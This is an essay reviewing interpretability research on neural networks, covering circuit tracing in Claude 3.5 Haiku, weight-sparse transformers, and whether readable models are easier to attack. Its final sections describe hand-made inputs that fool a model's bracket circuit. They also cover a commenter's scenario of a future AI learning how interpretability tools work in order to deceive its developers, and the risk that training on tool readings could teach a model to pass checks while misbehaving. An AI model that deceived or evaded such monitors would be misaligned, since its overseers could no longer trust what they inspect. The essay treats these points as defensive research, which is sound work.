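Programmers name variables and divide a program into parts so that other people can read it, but nobody does this for a neural network. OpenAI explains in *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) that its researchers design the rules of training but not the behaviours that emerge. In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Amodei quotes a colleague at Anthropic who says that such systems are "grown more than they are built".

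Training also doesn't reward readability, because the score depends only on the output. Suppose one layer of a classifier holds its evidence for fur in one number, 0.8, and its evidence for whiskers in another, 0.2. A second network holds their sum, 1.0, and their difference, 0.6. Its next layer can recover the original numbers, since (1.0 + 0.6)/2 = 0.8 and (1.0 − 0.6)/2 = 0.2. The two networks give the same answers and get the same scores, but a person could label the numbers only in the first. There are endless ways to mix the two numbers and very few ways to keep them apart, much as Stoltzfus's ciliates had far more possible scrambled genes than unscrambled ones. The simple rule each unit applies can favour some arrangements, but not reliably the ones a person would choose.

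Superposition makes the numbers inside a network even harder to interpret, because the network represents more features than it has neurons. Amodei reports that Anthropic found over 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized model, and believes that even a small model may contain a billion or more concepts. On that estimate, the 30 million are at most about 3% of the total, so interpreting all of them would still leave most of the model unexplained.

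### Tracing circuits in a language model

A detailed attempt to interpret a commercial language model shows how these causes make models hard to interpret. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) trained a second network to imitate a model's neuron layers using features, only a few of which are active at once. They then replaced the neurons with these features to make a model that was easier to read. With 10 million features, the replacement for an 18-layer test model chose the same next token as the original in 50% of cases, excluding tokens the original predicted with high confidence.

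To study a single prompt, the researchers added correction terms that made the replacement model's output match the original's exactly. They also held fixed the model's attention, the mechanism that determines which earlier words it draws on. Each feature's activity then became a sum of contributions from earlier features, which the researchers could draw as a graph. Even a short prompt can produce millions of connections, so they kept only the most influential parts of the graph. This typically removed nine-tenths of the nodes, and the smaller graph explained about 20% less of the behaviour.

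Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model released in October 2024. When they asked the model for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the graph showed features for Dallas activating features for Texas, which helped produce "Austin". The researchers checked this in the original model by suppressing the Texas features and activating those for California, and the answer changed to "Sacramento".

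Researchers at Anthropic estimate that their attribution graphs, which trace the steps a language model takes from prompt to answer, gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) reports that a person needs a few hours to understand the circuits for a prompt of only tens of words. The graphs also leave out how the model directs its attention. When the model answered a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, the graph traced the answer to a feature marking option B as correct, but did not show how the model identified 1945 as the right year. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) later added explanations of attention to the graphs in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*.

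These obstacles could help an attacker, and they don't protect the model. When Ameisen and colleagues gave the model a request for malware with scrambled spelling and capitals, it refused. They couldn't trace the refusal to its source because nearly all the nodes for the scrambled words were correction terms, which nobody can interpret. They suggest that the request was too unlike the ordinary text they had used to train the features. A model may therefore be hardest to interpret when someone is attacking it with strange input. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) formally analyses how fragile such replacement networks are, and acknowledges that the analysis could in principle help an adversary produce misleading interpretations.

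The tests in *Circuit Tracing* measure whether its graphs describe the model correctly, not how well the model resists attacks. For example, the predicted influence of one feature on another had a correlation of 0.72 with the measured effect of switching off the first feature.

### Language models trained to be readable

If models are opaque mainly because training doesn't reward readability, changing the training should make them easier to read. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) tested this at OpenAI in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, using small language models trained on Python code. After each training step, they kept only the largest weights and set the rest to zero. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. Limiting the number of nonzero weights penalises the mixed arrangement in the fur and whiskers example, because the next layer needs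 two connections to recover the evidence for fur from a sum and a difference. It needs only one if fur has its own number.

Researchers gave sparse and ordinary (dense) language models 20 simple tasks, such as choosing a single or double quotation mark to close text that opened with a double one. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that could still do it when every other part of the model was frozen at its average activity. The circuits in a sparse model were about 16 times smaller than those in a dense model that predicted text equally well. The circuit for quotation marks had 12 nodes and 9 connections. One part detects a quotation mark, another identifies its type, and attention copies the type to the end of the text.

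Making a model sparser while holding its total number of weights fixed simplified its circuits but made it less capable. Larger models improved this trade-off, but Gao and colleagues had difficulty keeping models readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. Sparse models also take 100 to 1,000 times as much computing to train and run as dense models of similar ability, so the researchers don't expect them to match the most capable models.

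Even readable circuits take time to understand. Gao and colleagues interpreted three by hand, and each took about a day of one researcher's time. Amodei expects a model to contain millions of circuits. At a day each, one researcher would need about 4,000 working years to interpret a million, although AI systems could do much of this work.

In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) used a language model to automate a related task. They set one weight to zero, recorded where the model's predictions changed, and had the language model write a short rule describing those places. They then restored the weight only where the rule applied. A rule passed if restoring it there recovered at least 75% of the weight's effect, if restoring it everywhere else recovered no more than 25%, and if the rule covered at most half of the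 text. The table gives the percentage of nonzero weights with a passing rule.

| Model | Tested on the text used to write the rule | Reliable across ten new samples of text |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse, trained on Python code | 37.3 | 15.0 |
| Sparse, trained on simple stories | 21.4 | 9.6 |
| Dense, trained on simple stories | 13.2 | 1.5 |
| Dense, trained on general text | 12.0 | 0.4 |

The two models trained on simple stories give the fairest comparison because they share an architecture and training text. Sparsity raised the reliable share from 1.5% to 9.6%, but most nonzero weights in both sparse models still had no reliable short rule.

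Making a model easier to understand may not always make it less capable. In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) describe Steerling-8B, a Guide Labs model that traces its output to the input, the training data and concepts people understand. They report that its representations matched such concepts better as they used more computing, and that it competes with open models trained with 2 to 16 times as much. These are the company's results for its own product. The forum post *Steerling-8B* objects that the model appears to have been trained to match labelled concepts, so it might look interpretable even if the concepts had no causal effect on its decisions. Switching a concept off and checking whether the output changes as predicted would help settle this.

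### Brains, parasites and optimism

Pope (2021), in *The Case for Radical Optimism about Interpretability*, argues that evolution did not select for readable brains, yet neuroscientists have had striking success in understanding them. In 1953, researchers found that electrically stimulating certain regions of a rat's brain was rewarding, and the same kind of stimulation has worked in every vertebrate tested since. Pope concludes that capable and readable designs must be fairly easy to find, and that engineers who aim for them should do better than evolution.

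He also suggests why artificial networks lag behind. Brains have sparse connections, which should favor giving each concept its own neuron, an idea that fits Gao and colleagues' later results. Artificial networks often train with dropout, which switches off neurons at random so that the network depends less on any one of them. If each neuron has a 10% chance of being off, a concept stored in one neuron is lost 10% of the time, while a concept stored in three neurons, any of which is enough, is lost only 0.1% of the time (0.1³). On this account, making a network robust to noise makes it harder to interpret, even without an adversary.

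A commenter on the post replied that brains are a poor guide because they face pressures that artificial networks don't. Brains have to survive blows to the head and parasites that try to control them, so they need a lot of redundancy, which is why putting an electrode in roughly the right area works. Artificial networks instead compress as much as possible into their weights. The commenter compared them to the shortest possible program for a task, which would be hard to change or explain.

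Pope answered that resistance to parasites should make brains less interpretable, "if anything". He argued that brains have several reward centres that are easy to activate, which is a terrible defence against a parasite. He also pointed out that if the brain is easier to interpret because it trades performance for safety, making artificial networks more reliable might make them easier to interpret too.

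The two sides drew opposite conclusions from the same pressure. The commenter is right that redundancy can make a system easier to stimulate, but it also hides what each part does when experimenters disable one part at a time, as in Salathé and Soyer's simulated networks. Neither effect shows whether parasites made brains easier or harder to understand overall.

The electrode experiments are also weaker evidence of readability than they seem. Pope counts a system as interpretable if people can understand its algorithms or change its internal states with predictable results. Stimulating a reward centre is an example of the second, which doesn't require understanding. The jewel wasp also changes its victim's behaviour predictably without understanding its brain. The experiments show that brains are easy to steer for someone with direct access to them. This counts against the idea that parasites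 made brains hard to tamper with, though an electrode may bypass some of the countermeasures Del Giudice proposed, because the stimulated cells release their usual mixture of signals.

Lindsey and colleagues are less optimistic about what evolution and training have in common. They describe both as simple processes that produce intricate mechanisms, and they compare their tools to a biologist's microscope. Amodei likewise lists economies, snowflakes and brain development among the systems that people understand in principle but not in detail. Wentworth's evidence of recurring designs in cells is a reason to think that people can understand some of the intricacy in both cases. But if training produces tangled networks without parasites, parasites aren't needed to explain the tangle in a brain. They may still have added to it, but comparing brains with trained networks can't show how much.

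### Whether readable models would be easier to exploit

The sparse models provide a small test of whether readability helps an attacker. One of Gao and colleagues' circuits determines whether a Python list should end with one closing bracket or two. It detects opening brackets and averages the detector's activity over all the preceding text. A high average indicates a list within a list. In a simplified version, one opening bracket in 20 tokens gives an average of 0.05 and two give 0.10, so a threshold of 0.075 separates them.

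After working this out, the researchers predicted two ways to fool the model. An unmatched opening bracket in a comment before a simple list raises the average, so the model closes the list twice. A very long list lowers the average, and two opening brackets in 40 tokens also give 0.05, so the model closes the list only once. Both attacks worked. The long list also fooled dense models of similar ability, so the weakness found by reading the sparse model did not come from making it readable. These were two hand-made attacks, and the main experiments did not compare how well sparse and dense models resist attacks in general.

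Studies differ on whether the transparency of concept bottleneck models makes them more or less robust. These models score an input on concepts that people have named, then base their decision on the scores. *When Interpretability Becomes a Liability* (2026) argues that this gives attackers a small set of meaningful targets. Suppose a bird classifier answers "eagle" when 3 × (hooked beak) − 4 × (webbed feet) is positive, and a photograph scores 0.6 for hooked beak and 0.4 for webbed feet. The total is 0.2, and an attacker can calculate the smallest change that brings it to zero. That change has length 0.2/√(3² + 4²), or 0.04, and it lowers the beak score by 0.024 and raises the feet score by 0.032.

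An attacker who can only submit photographs still has to find one that produces those scores. *Are Inherently Interpretable Models More Robust?* (2025) altered the inputs to models that predict the emotion in music. All the models had performed similarly before the attack, but afterward a concept bottleneck model usually made much smaller errors than the black-box models. It had received no adversarial training. The two results are compatible if readable concepts are a weakness mainly when an attacker can access them directly, although the music study covers only one task.

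Interpretability may also help developers more than attackers, who can often succeed without understanding the model. Developers have to find weaknesses they haven't yet seen anyone exploit. Amodei hopes that looking inside models will eventually let developers systematically block jailbreaks (inputs that get around a model's safeguards), which they can now find only by trying them.

*The Defender's Advantage of Interpretability* (2022) makes a related argument about a different danger, that research meant to make AI safer might also make it more powerful. It borrows a distinction from biosecurity between creating a more dangerous virus to study it, which produces the threat before the remedy, and improving ventilation, which protects people without helping anyone build a weapon. Interpretability tools, on this view, are more like ventilation. Developers who discover that a model is dangerous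 can act at once, but they would need further research to use the same knowledge to build a more capable model. The tools also work on small models and during training, before deployment. The advantage varies, according to the post, and understanding one phenomenon very well might have almost none.

A commenter objected that publishing an interpretability tool may help the AI system it is meant to inspect. A future system trained on the whole internet would know how the tool works and what its developers expect to see, and could try to deceive them. The commenter therefore recommended keeping the best tools offline. In *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025), by contrast, Anthropic released its method for anyone to use on models with public weights.

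Keeping interpretability tools offline would be security by obscurity, with its usual drawbacks. Open design would need a secret key, which a published interpretability tool doesn't automatically have. Developers could create something like a key by publishing the method but keeping secret which features they monitor and which prompts they test with. They would also have to avoid training the model on the tool's readings, since this could teach it to pass the tool's checks while continuing to misbehave.
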